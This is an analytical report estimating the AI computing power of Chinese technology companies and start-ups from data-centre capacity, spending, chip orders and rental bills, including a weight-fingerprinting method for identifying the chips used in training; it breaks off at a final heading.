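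Some of the capacity is empty. Chinese operators originally built for many small customers, and Everlyn and colleagues say this left the industry with too much space and high vacancy rates even as AI companies ran short of capacity. SemiAnalysis does not think the new AI campuses are empty, and in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) dispute the common picture of the region as full of unused halls. At the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, owned by the wind-turbine maker Envision, two internet companies arranged in advance to take all four phases. Old buildings can have high vacancy while new ones are leased in advance.

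Leased data-centre space can sit empty until chips arrive. Envision finished Galaxy's first phase in August 2026, but Epoch AI counts no compute there until 1 November. Goldman Sachs reported in July that customers in China were moving into new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce.

At Horinger's rate, a gigawatt of new AI capacity takes about 480,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in all of 2026, enough for less than 2 GW. China has about 20 GW of data centres with delivery dates, and at its 2026 output Huawei would need about eleven years to fill them all with Ascends. Much of that space will go to ordinary servers, and Huawei's output should grow, but a lack of chips would still limit Chinese AI companies long before a lack of data centres did.

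Operators' claims about capacity can mislead for the same reason. Envision told Global Times (*Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026) that Galaxy can support a million GPUs, but Epoch AI estimates that Galaxy held 48,000 H100e in November. A million is what Envision hopes the campus will hold, perhaps at its stated total planned capacity of 2 GW. Tan and colleagues put the planned IT capacity at 800 MW.

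### Chinese chips and the cost of a watt

The gap between Horinger and Abilene also matters when comparing Chinese companies, because some have more imported chips than others. Goldman estimated that Chinese AI chips provide 10% to 30% as much compute per watt as imported ones. Each unit of compute from Chinese chips also requires two to four times as much capital expenditure, according to UDN's account of the same research.

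Horinger's 480 H100e per megawatt is 39% of Abilene's rate, above the top of Goldman's range. The gap between Horinger's rate and Goldman's range probably comes from numerical precision. Epoch AI's site estimates use the 910C's peak 8-bit speed, which the chip reaches only with integers. A model that runs in 8-bit floating point on the H100 needs 16 bits on the 910C, which halves the number of H100e each 910C counts as. For such models, Horinger would have about 40,000 H100e, or 240 per megawatt, which is 19% of Abilene's rate and in the middle of Goldman's range.

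According to Goldman, a server of 910Bs or 910Cs produces between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as one with Nvidia's H800s. Based on peak arithmetic speed, the 910B should produce about a third as many and the 910C about four-fifths. DeepSeek's researchers got better results, about 60% of an H100's performance from a 910C, so output depends a good deal on the model and on how well engineers have adapted it to the chip.

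Epoch AI's cost figures don't support Goldman's cost ratio, because Epoch AI assumes the same $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for every site, whatever chips it holds and whatever it costs to build there. Horinger's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion is about $79,000 per H100e, compared with $31,000 at Abilene, but that ratio of 2.6 reflects only the difference in compute per watt. Actual construction costs differ greatly between sites. Tan and colleagues found that Envision built Galaxy's first phase for a fifth of what it would cost in the United States.

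Goldman's range implies that 1 GW of imported chips provides as much compute as 3 to 10 GW of Chinese chips, so two Chinese companies with the same power capacity could have very different amounts of compute.

### How far the ranking holds

A company's share of data-centre power probably differs from its share of AI compute, because the available evidence suggests that companies use different fractions of their power for AI and run different chips. Dividing the national stock in proportion to power would give ByteDance, which has 22% of the capacity, about 730,000 of the 3.3 million H100e inside China, but this assumes that all companies are alike in both respects.

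Huawei is the clearest exception. It has the least power of the five, at 1.0 GW, but its Horinger and Wuhu sites together use 367 MW, more than a third of that. Epoch AI finds AI chips in both. If ByteDance used the same share of its capacity for AI, it would have nearly 2 GW of AI data centres in China, but nobody has identified that much. The largest site Epoch AI connects with ByteDance in its published pages uses 221 MW, and that connection is speculative.

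ByteDance occupies nearly five times as much data-centre capacity in China as Baidu, so Baidu could have more AI compute only with a much higher share of AI servers or far better chips. ByteDance occupies only 1.4 times as much as Alibaba. If Alibaba used half of its Chinese capacity for AI and ByteDance used a third, Alibaba would have slightly more power for AI. Based on power capacity, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably have more AI compute than Baidu, but capacity measures the size of their data centres and does not show how many AI chips any of them has.

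## Spending and chip orders of the largest companies

A company's spending is a better guide to how many chips it has than the size of its data centres. The usual figure is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets. It includes buildings, memory and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and usually leaves out rent on leased computing. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are listed and publish accounts every quarter. ByteDance, the largest buyer, is private, so almost every figure for it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

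SemiAnalysis puts the four companies' combined capital expenditure at about $35 billion in 2024, more than $50 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2026, according to UDN. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, about seven times as much. By company, in billions of yuan:

| Company | 2025 | 2026 | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150, or about 175 | plans for more than 200, or for 400–500 | unnamed people |
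| Alibaba | 126 (April 2025 to March 2026) | 50.5 in July–September | company accounts |
| Tencent | 79.2 | 166.1 in January–September | company accounts |
| Baidu | – | about 40 for the year | industry forecast |

Alibaba, whose accounts give the clearest figure in the 2024 total, spent 86 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the year to March 2025, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from a Bank of Finland research institute. That leaves about $23 billion of the total for the other three companies.

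The 2025 figures are consistent with SemiAnalysis's total. If the lower number for ByteDance is right, the first three companies spent 355 billion yuan, or about $51 billion. But SemiAnalysis may have relied on the same press reports for ByteDance, so the match is only weak support for ByteDance's figure, which most needs checking.

Two reports from the same month give very different figures for ByteDance's planned spending in 2026. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported more than 200 billion yuan, up from a preliminary 160 billion. Bloomberg's sources described discussions of 400 to 500 billion yuan, or as much as US$70 billion, according to *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), where the headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The sources also described discussions of roughly US$100 billion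 in 2027 if conditions were favourable, but said the plans were preliminary and that ByteDance adjusts them at least every quarter.

SemiAnalysis's $100 billion total, about 670 billion yuan, fits ByteDance's smaller plan better. Tencent will spend almost 250 billion yuan in 2026 if its fourth quarter matches its third. Baidu will probably spend about 40 billion, and Alibaba between 126 billion (its last full year) and 200 billion (four times its latest quarter). That leaves 180 to 260 billion for ByteDance. SemiAnalysis published its total in September, before Tencent reported a very large third quarter, so it may have assumed less for Tencent and more for ByteDance. If it expected Tencent to continue at its second-quarter pace, ByteDance's share could be as high as 310 billion, still well short of 400 billion.

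ByteDance's profits also make the larger plan, for $70 billion, harder to believe. They fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate, the plan would use up nearly two years of profit.

### ByteDance's 85 billion yuan

The best-known figure for ByteDance's chip purchases is 85 billion yuan, but reports differ on whether this was its 2025 spending or its 2026 budget. Reuters, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that ByteDance spent roughly that much on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China (Rajan, 2025). Reuters could not verify this. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that ByteDance budgeted 85 billion for AI processors in 2026, out of 160 billion in total capital expenditure,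 according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025).

Unlike the Financial Times version, the first version is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At 2025 prices, 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) would have bought more than a million H20s, but judging by its revenue, Nvidia sold only about 490,000 in all of China that year. If ByteDance did spend the money on Nvidia products, most of it must have gone on things other than H20s, such as graphics cards, complete servers or chips in rented data centres. Or the figure may be a 2026 budget wrongly attributed to 2025.

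The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. By Omdia's estimate, that was slightly more chips than Meta bought (about 224,000) but fewer than Microsoft bought (485,000).

The comparison with Meta is misleading, however, because the Chinese figures include the H20, according to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Nvidia stopped selling the H800 in China in October 2023, so most of the 230,000 were probably H20s. If all were, each company gained only about 35,000 H100e, roughly 15% of what Meta would have gained from 224,000 H100s. Together the two companies would account for about 42% of the 1.09 million H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024.

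Few of these chips seem to have reached outside customers. Omdia's *China Hyperscalers Commercialize AI Amid Export Restrictions but Modern GPUs Remain Limited* (July 2025) reported that Chinese hyperscalers had stockpiled H800s and H20s but that customers could rarely find them in the companies' cloud services. Later that year, Tencent explained that it was putting its own needs ahead of renting chips out.

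### ByteDance's Chinese suppliers

ByteDance's main Chinese suppliers are Huawei and Cambricon, and in 2026 it began adding smaller ones. The Standard's *ByteDance in talks with China's Iluvatar CoreX to purchase AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story from June, reported that Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chip designer, expected to ship ByteDance at least 50,000 chips that year, mostly for inference. Reuters' sources said the deal was not final, but Liu (2026) reported the same month that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price.

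An order of 50,000 Iluvatar chips would take up about 0.3% of a 200-billion-yuan ByteDance budget. The broker Huatai Securities put the average price of Iluvatar's inference chips at 12,000 yuan, so the order would cost about 600 million yuan. It would still be a big sale for Iluvatar, which Huatai expected to ship a little over 100,000 chips in the whole year.

At the end of 2025 ByteDance was considering an order for about $5.7 billion of Huawei chips, according to Znews' *Công ty mẹ TikTok chi 14 tỷ USD cho Nvidia* (2025). That would buy 360,000 to 500,000 chips, or roughly 250,000 to 290,000 H100 equivalents, at the card prices TrendForce reported in 2026 (80,000 yuan for an Ascend 950PR and 110,000 for a 910C). The order would be about 30% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Nobody has reported whether ByteDance placed it.

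ByteDance is also designing its own chip. Znews describes a team of more than 1,000 people and a processor that should match the H20 at a lower cost, which would make it worth about 0.15 H100e. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, July 2026) reported that ByteDance wanted the chip ready within months and that the American chip company Qualcomm was helping to secure factory capacity. ByteDance has separately agreed to buy millions of chips from Qualcomm for its AI agents, according to Bloomberg, which did not name the model, so the order can't be converted to H100e.

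### Tencent's late surge

Tencent's spending varies widely from quarter to quarter. It was 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, down 24% on a year earlier, according to Tencent (2025). Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026) reported 52.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and 81.4 billion in the third. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs and other analysts expected 90 to 100 billion yuan for the whole year, according to UDN's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026), but Tencent had spent more than 166 billion by the end of September.

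Even those numbers leave out much of what Tencent paid for compute. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but without advance payments for compute it would have been 16.9 billion, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The advance payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, slightly more than the quarter's capital expenditure. Tencent counted them in its operating cash flow, which suggests they were for rented computing, though the company did not say so. The deposit on the lease it reportedly signed with Oracle would account for only about 14 billion yuan of the total.

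Very little of the surge can have gone to H200s, because Nvidia's licensed sales to all Chinese customers in roughly the same months were $2.4 billion, or 16 billion yuan, a fifth of Tencent's capital expenditure for the quarter. The money more likely went to Chinese chips, which Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, had said in May would become available in large quantities in the second half of the year. Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese supplier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, and Tencent also buys Baidu's Kunlunxin chips.

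But purchases from Huawei can't explain the whole increase either. If Tencent had spent half of the 81.4 billion yuan on Ascends at TrendForce's prices, it would have bought 250,000 to 290,000 H100e in three months, about as much as Huawei was making in a quarter for all its customers. Tencent must have spent much of the money on buildings, memory and other equipment, or on chips that will arrive later.

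### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba's capital expenditure rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the year to March 2026 and was 50.5 billion in the latest quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. In August Alibaba sold $10 billion of new shares to pay for computing infrastructure and AI data centres. Much of what it buys serves other companies, and its cloud revenue from external customers grew 64% in the September quarter (Alibaba, 2026).

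There is much less evidence of which chips Alibaba buys. It plans 380 to 480 billion yuan of capital expenditure for 2025 to 2027, and 70% of its chip spending would go to Chinese products, according to UDN's May summary. Some of that goes to Alibaba's own chip designer, T-Head. IDC counted 265,000 T-Head cards shipped in 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and about 141,000 in the first half of 2026. At ChinaTalk's average of 0.15 H100e per chip, these shipments total only about 61,000 H100e, and Alibaba may not have kept all of them.

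Alibaba's next T-Head chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to go on sale in early 2027. In November 2026, T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. Its prospectus should show how much of its revenue comes from Alibaba, which would help to separate the chips Alibaba designs from the chips it owns.

Baidu spends far less and also designs chips. Its chip unit, Kunlunxin, shipped 116,000 cards in 2025 and about 80,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. At ChinaTalk's rating of 0.13 H100e per card, those shipments total about 25,000 H100e, some of it in Tencent's data centres. Baidu (2026) reports that its revenue from renting out GPUs nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but rental income can grow through higher prices or heavier use of existing machines as well as through more chips.

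### From yuan to H100e

A spending plan can be turned into computing power in three steps:

*H100e = capital expenditure × share spent on AI chips ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip*

ByteDance plans to spend 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. This estimate assumes that it could spend all its chip money on H200s, each worth 1 H100e. The share that would go to chips is uncertain. It would be about 43% if the budget for AI processors stayed at the 85 billion yuan reported by the Financial Times while the total rose to 200 billion. This is possible, because one of Feng's sources attributed part of the increase to the price of memory. In a high case, the share would be 63%, based on spending 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips out of the original 160 billion. That would be 125 billion yuan of the larger total.

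An H200 could cost as little as $20,000, the price per chip in The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025) for a possible trial order of 20,000. The range that You and colleagues use goes up to $30,000.

| Spending on chips | At $30,000 per H200 | At $20,000 per H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 billion yuan | 425,000 H100e | 640,000 H100e |
| 125 billion yuan | 625,000 H100e | 940,000 H100e |

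The highest result is a little over twice the lowest, even assuming the 200 billion yuan figure is correct. If Bloomberg's sources were right about 400 to 500 billion yuan, every figure in the table would at least double.

The table shows what ByteDance could afford, but its purchases in 2026 were probably well below even the lowest figure unless it bought a lot of smuggled chips. It cannot have bought anywhere near that many H200s, because Nvidia sold at most about 110,000 to all Chinese customers by late October. Huawei could not have made up the difference either. At TrendForce's prices, all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would cost about 130 billion yuan. ByteDance's chip budget would buy between two thirds and nearly all of them, and Huawei has many other customers.

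### Orders that went unfilled

Chinese companies' plans to buy Nvidia chips have often failed. In September 2025, the Chinese government told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Some companies had not wanted the card because they thought it was expensive for its performance and hoped Washington would allow sales of a better one.

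By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, about a third of what the four big companies were due to invest in 2026.

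Nvidia told customers that it could not guarantee delivery. One source said that buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Another said that Nvidia could make no more than 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, while orders from China alone had passed 6 million. Like other cards that fall under the export limit, each RTX PRO 5500 is worth at most about 0.3 H100e. The difference between the order and the likely delivery is then large:

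| | Cards | H100e, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the three companies | 3,000,000 | 900,000 |
| If Nvidia fills 10% | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| If Nvidia fills 5% | 150,000 | 45,000 |

The companies probably never expected to receive all 3 million, so the order is a poor measure of both demand and supply, as were the H200 applications for sites abroad. Nvidia told customers to expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, so only the samples could belong in a count of compute for 2026.

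ByteDance also made little progress on its plan to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, at least for the H200s the plan depended on. Beijing had still not cleared imports of them when Feng wrote in May. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter would cover only a sixth of the plan, even if ByteDance had been the only customer.

### The 2027 budgets

After BIS restricted rented compute in November 2026, the three companies began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to four people cited in a December Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting them to Chinese chips. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas. None of the companies had decided how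 much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it backs, although Huawei will probably remain its largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head. ByteDance intends to spend more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

Thirty billion yuan is only about an eighth of what Tencent is likely to invest in 2026. If Tencent moved half of the 30 billion to Huawei, it could buy roughly 95,000 to 110,000 H100e at TrendForce's prices, slightly more than the same money would buy in H200s at $25,000 each. On real workloads it would get less, if Goldman Sachs is right about how much more compute costs on Chinese chips.

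Chinese factories can't make enough chips for the buyers they already have. SMIC has had trouble expanding, and the November rule also cut Chinese designers off from most advanced production at TSMC and Samsung. Companies that own or back a chip designer face the same shortage, because T-Head, Enflame and ByteDance's chip team all need a factory to make their chips. More spending in 2027 would mostly raise prices and change which companies get the chips. It would increase supply only slowly, as new production lines open.

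Reuters' sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, and one said that Tencent would spend less in 2027 than in 2026. But Tencent's managers had told investors on 18 November that they expected capital expenditure to stay near its current peak through 2027 and to fall from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). Four quarters at the latest level would come to about 325 billion yuan, an increase of almost a third. The managers' statement is on the record, but the source spoke later, when Tencent had had more time to study the rule.

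Mitchell also told investors that Tencent could run both its WorkBuddy AI office agent and the models it offers to cloud customers entirely on Chinese chips. The company expects training to suffer, and its next large model may take longer to develop because advanced compute is less available abroad.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent compared

The different measures do not give the same ratio among the three companies. With Tencent set at 1 in each row:

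| Measure | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | 1.0 | – | 1 |
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | 1.9–2.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Capital expenditure, 2025 and 2026 together | 1.1–1.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Data-centre power in China, end of 2026 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1 |

The two-year row assumes that ByteDance spends between 200 and 310 billion yuan in 2026, that Tencent spends as much in the last quarter as in the third, and that Alibaba has spent at its September-quarter rate since April. Using Bloomberg's highest figure for ByteDance would raise ByteDance's ratio to about 2.

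ByteDance has a larger share of the chips than of the spending for two reasons. It leases nearly all its data centres in China, so it spends a smaller share of its capital expenditure on buildings than Tencent, which builds about half of its data centres. It is also probably the largest renter of compute abroad, and these figures exclude rent.

The evidence best fits a ratio of about three to two to two for the AI compute of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. ByteDance's lead is fairly secure, because it ranks first or ties for first on every measure. The size of that lead depends on unnamed sources, and ByteDance could have anywhere from slightly more compute than the other two to twice as much. Alibaba and Tencent are about equally likely to be second. Alibaba had more data-centre power and spent more in 2025, while Tencent spent more in 2026 but may not yet have received the chips that money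 bought.

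## The start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

The start-ups rent most of their compute, so many of the chips they use already count towards the totals for Alibaba, other Chinese clouds or data centres in Southeast Asia. There are four kinds of evidence about each start-up's share. DeepSeek's technical papers give the number of chip-hours a model took. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending on compute when they listed in Hong Kong. Reporters and US officials have described particular purchases and leases. In November 2026, a researcher found traces of the hardware in the models.

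DeepSeek has its own fleet of chips to estimate, whereas for the other three start-ups the question is mainly how much compute they rent. In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu said that DeepSeek had probably run its own data centre since 2019, a practice it took from the hedge fund it grew out of.

### What one training run shows

DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model, from December 2024, reports that the training took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips:

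*2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days*

The run cost about $5.6 million at the paper's assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H800. Many readers took this as the cost of DeepSeek's whole effort. Allen objected in written testimony to the US House science committee that this figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand and the compute it needs to serve users.

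The figure is even less useful for estimating the size of the fleet. A company with only those 2,048 chips could train six such models a year. With 50,000 chips, a company could train V3 in under two and a half days, or train it on a small share of them over two months while using the rest for other work.

In March 2025 DeepSeek also published a day's statistics from the system that serves V3 and its successor R1. The system used about 1,800 H800s on average and 2,200 at its peak. If the training cluster was busy with another model that day, DeepSeek needed at least 4,000 H800s in total.

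### DeepSeek's fleet

In early 2025 SemiAnalysis claimed that DeepSeek and its hedge-fund parent had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. Some commentators reported this as 50,000 H100s, but the Hopper generation also includes the slower H20. SemiAnalysis estimated about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up the rest. That comes to about 24,500 H100e, roughly half the compute of 50,000 H100s.

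The H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate are disputed, since Nvidia could never legally sell that chip in China. In June 2025 a US official accused DeepSeek of having large numbers of them. Nvidia, which is not a neutral source, replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. No published evidence settles the question. Without the H100s, the estimate falls to about 14,500 H100e.

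In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the allegation that intermediaries installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the server makers' inspections, then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. Two months later a senior Trump administration official told reporters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)).

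At about 2.5 H100e each, 5,000 Blackwells would add 12,500 H100e, raising SemiAnalysis's estimated total by half. But "several thousand" could as easily mean 2,000, the number Kasanmascheff gives for the same report in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

### The plan for Ulanqab

DeepSeek's largest known project is a planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, where Bloomberg's sources say it plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs. TechNode reports that DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models and has no current plans to train on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts the site at Ulanqab, with a capacity of roughly 1 GW and partial operation from late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this, and it is unclear whether anyone has signed a contract.

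At just over 0.5 H100e each, the 160,000 chips equal about 81,000 H100e, more than three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's whole fleet in early 2025. Memory bandwidth is arguably the better measure because the chips are for inference. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* lists 4 terabytes per second for each chip, so by that measure they would match about 190,000 H100s.

The order would fill only a small part of the site. Epoch AI found 480 H100e per megawatt at Huawei's Horinger data centre, and at that rate 81,000 H100e would need about 170 MW.

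Shortages of memory and other parts could hold Huawei's 950DT output to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and supplying even the first 160,000 chips could take more than a year, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. DeepSeek has said that scarce high-end compute already limits the capacity of its V4-Pro service and that the price should drop sharply once Huawei's new systems arrive in volume, as CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports.

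### Z.ai and MiniMax: from rent to chips

The accounts of a company that rents its compute contain a bill, and a bill can be converted into chips:

*average number of chips = spending ÷ price per chip-hour ÷ hours in the period*

Z.ai's listing documents put computing services at about 1.55 billion yuan of its research spending in 2024 and 1.15 billion in the first half of 2025, roughly 70% of the research budget in both periods. MiniMax's documents give about $142 million for cloud computing used in training from January to September 2025. The table assumes 7.2 yuan to the dollar and DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour:

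| Company and period | Spending on compute | H100-hours | Average number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 2024 | $216 million | 108 million | 12,000 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $160 million | 80 million | 18,000 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | 71 million | 11,000 |

For the whole of 2025, Z.ai reported about 3.2 billion yuan of research spending and MiniMax about $250 million. If compute took the same share of that spending as before, Z.ai again rented about 18,000 H100s and MiniMax slightly more than 11,000.

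These estimates depend heavily on the assumed rental price. The estimate for Z.ai in early 2025 falls to about 16,000 at $2.35 an hour, SemiAnalysis's August 2026 figure for a one-year H100 contract. It rises to 23,000 at roughly $1.60 an hour, the price in the lease that Tencent reportedly signed with Oracle. The bills may also cover storage, networking and chips that cost more per H100e than an H100 does, which would lower the count. The spending covers only research and training, so the count excludes the chips that answer customers' requests.

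At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, their combined compute spending in 2025 would pay for about 29,000 H100s. Nvidia sold only about 116,000 H800s in China, so the two companies would have been renting a quarter of those chips if they used only H800s. Some of their compute must have come from A800s, H20s, Chinese chips, smuggled chips or machines abroad.

Z.ai has gone furthest in using Chinese hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a study of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026, found that Z.ai was the only notable laboratory that had disclosed training on Ascends. Z.ai said in a job advertisement that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. Outlook Business reports that Z.ai has also finished a data centre designed for Chinese processors. But Epoch AI guesses that Chinese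 laboratories rarely use domestic chips for pre-training large models, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, though they often use them for inference.

### Moonshot's rented machines

Moonshot is private and doesn't publish compute spending that could be used to estimate its capacity. For its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers providers abroad (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

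Moonshot's finances loosely limit how much compute it can rent. The company raised $2 billion in May 2026 and had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million that July, according to *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี*, an article on the Thai news site MGR Online. At $2.35 an hour, that revenue would be enough to rent about 15,000 H100s for a year. The $2 billion would be enough for 97,000, but Moonshot won't spend all of it on compute.

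The individual deals that have been reported are much smaller than that. In November 2026 Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 B300s, or about 640 H100e. Moonshot disputes the documents. The Business Times, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot also scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre. At the H100 price, that money would have paid for about 7,300 H100e for a year, and probably more, because Blackwells tend to be cheaper per unit of compute.

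The most serious accusation comes from the US government. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He gave no numbers and published no evidence. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless. In the same post, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did respond to that charge, telling a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the architecture.

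Moonshot reportedly depends on H20s to serve users. It recommends at least 64 of them to run K3, and it ran short of capacity soon after the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware. The 64 chips provide fewer than 10 H100e of computing power, but K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about 30 H20s.

### Traces of Blackwell in the models

The press reports about DeepSeek and Moonshot rest on unnamed sources, and Kratsios's claim rests on undisclosed intelligence. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published evidence from the weights of open models, which are the adjustable numbers that developers release for anyone to download. DePue concluded that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group began their training on Blackwells.

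The method relies on how software fills a model with random-looking starting values before training. A formula generates these values from a single number called the seed. A graphics processor splits this job among thousands of parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. In DePue's simplified example, cited by Kasanmascheff, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same values land in positions 1, 41 and 81. The layout therefore depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 processing units for Nvidia's Hoppers, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

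Training overwrites most of the starting values, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduce the surviving values, then tested the best candidates on weights not used in the search. The strongest match expected by chance was about 8 standard deviations, and the weakest of the six results was 49.

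The physical tests are even more persuasive. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced none of them but did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values in the older V3, which the B300 could not. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows in Kimi K3. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time.

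AMD's MI300X chip can imitate the Blackwell layouts with about half of its units switched off. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some values differently. Of the 377 values that could distinguish the two makers, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The possibility remains open for the other five models, though it is hard to see why a lab would run a whole cluster of AMD chips with half their units off.

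The result doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. Smugglers could have brought them into China, or the developers could have rented them in Malaysia. It also doesn't prove that Blackwells did the training, because the starting values take very little computation to generate, and one rented server could have produced them before the developer moved the model to other machines. A developer would have little reason to do that, and DePue's report says that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwells also did the training (The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*).

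### How many Blackwells?

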